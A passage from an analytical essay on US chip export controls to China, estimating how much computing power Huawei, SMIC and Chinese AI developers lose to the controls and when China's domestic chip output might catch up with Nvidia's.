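Without any controls, Chinese companies would have much more computing power and would make less of it themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance could buy as many of Nvidia's best processors as they could afford. Huawei could have its designs made at TSMC with Korean memory, as it did for many of its Ascend chips, which would make it a stronger rival to Nvidia than it is now. SMIC would lose its most important customer for advanced chips and become a weaker rival to TSMC.

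SMIC might still have advanced faster in manufacturing, because it could have bought EUV machines. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that the company could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. That is plausible but far from certain. Samsung and Intel have the same machines but have struggled to win customers from TSMC, although neither had a home market as large as China's.

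The effect of the memory controls alone is easier to estimate. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, if it had enough HBM. That is 4.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. But the calculation depends on their high figure for SMIC's capacity. If SMIC instead makes 20,000 wafers a month, with 8,500 of them for phones and 0.3 defects per square centimetre, Huawei could make about 2.4 million Ascend 950s, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. That is roughly twice the computing power of the 950s it is expected to make.

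Triolo objects that Chinese companies keep releasing strong AI models, and that officials cannot say what the controls have slowed. The models show that the controls have not stopped Chinese AI, but they are poor evidence of self-sufficiency, because developers still rely heavily on Nvidia chips that they bought, rented or smuggled. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its main constraint. DeepSeek would gain little by making this up.

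Both sides could be right over different periods. Controls reduce China's computing power now, and the domestic industry they encourage might eventually make up the loss. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei can with Chinese HBM, and about 100 times as much in 2028. If the ratio kept halving every two years after 2028, Huawei would catch up around 2041, or around 2035 if it halved every year.

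In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which assumes 2 million memory wafers a month across China, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. A projection this far ahead is only a rough guide, since an EUV breakthrough in China or a war over Taiwan would change the figures.

The delay matters most to people who expect decisive advances in AI soon. Triolo, who is sceptical of this view, describes officials who think the first country to build a superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage within five to ten years. A computing lead that lasted until 2035 would cover nearly all of that period. A faster-growing Chinese chip industry is a more serious drawback for someone who expects AI to develop gradually over several decades.
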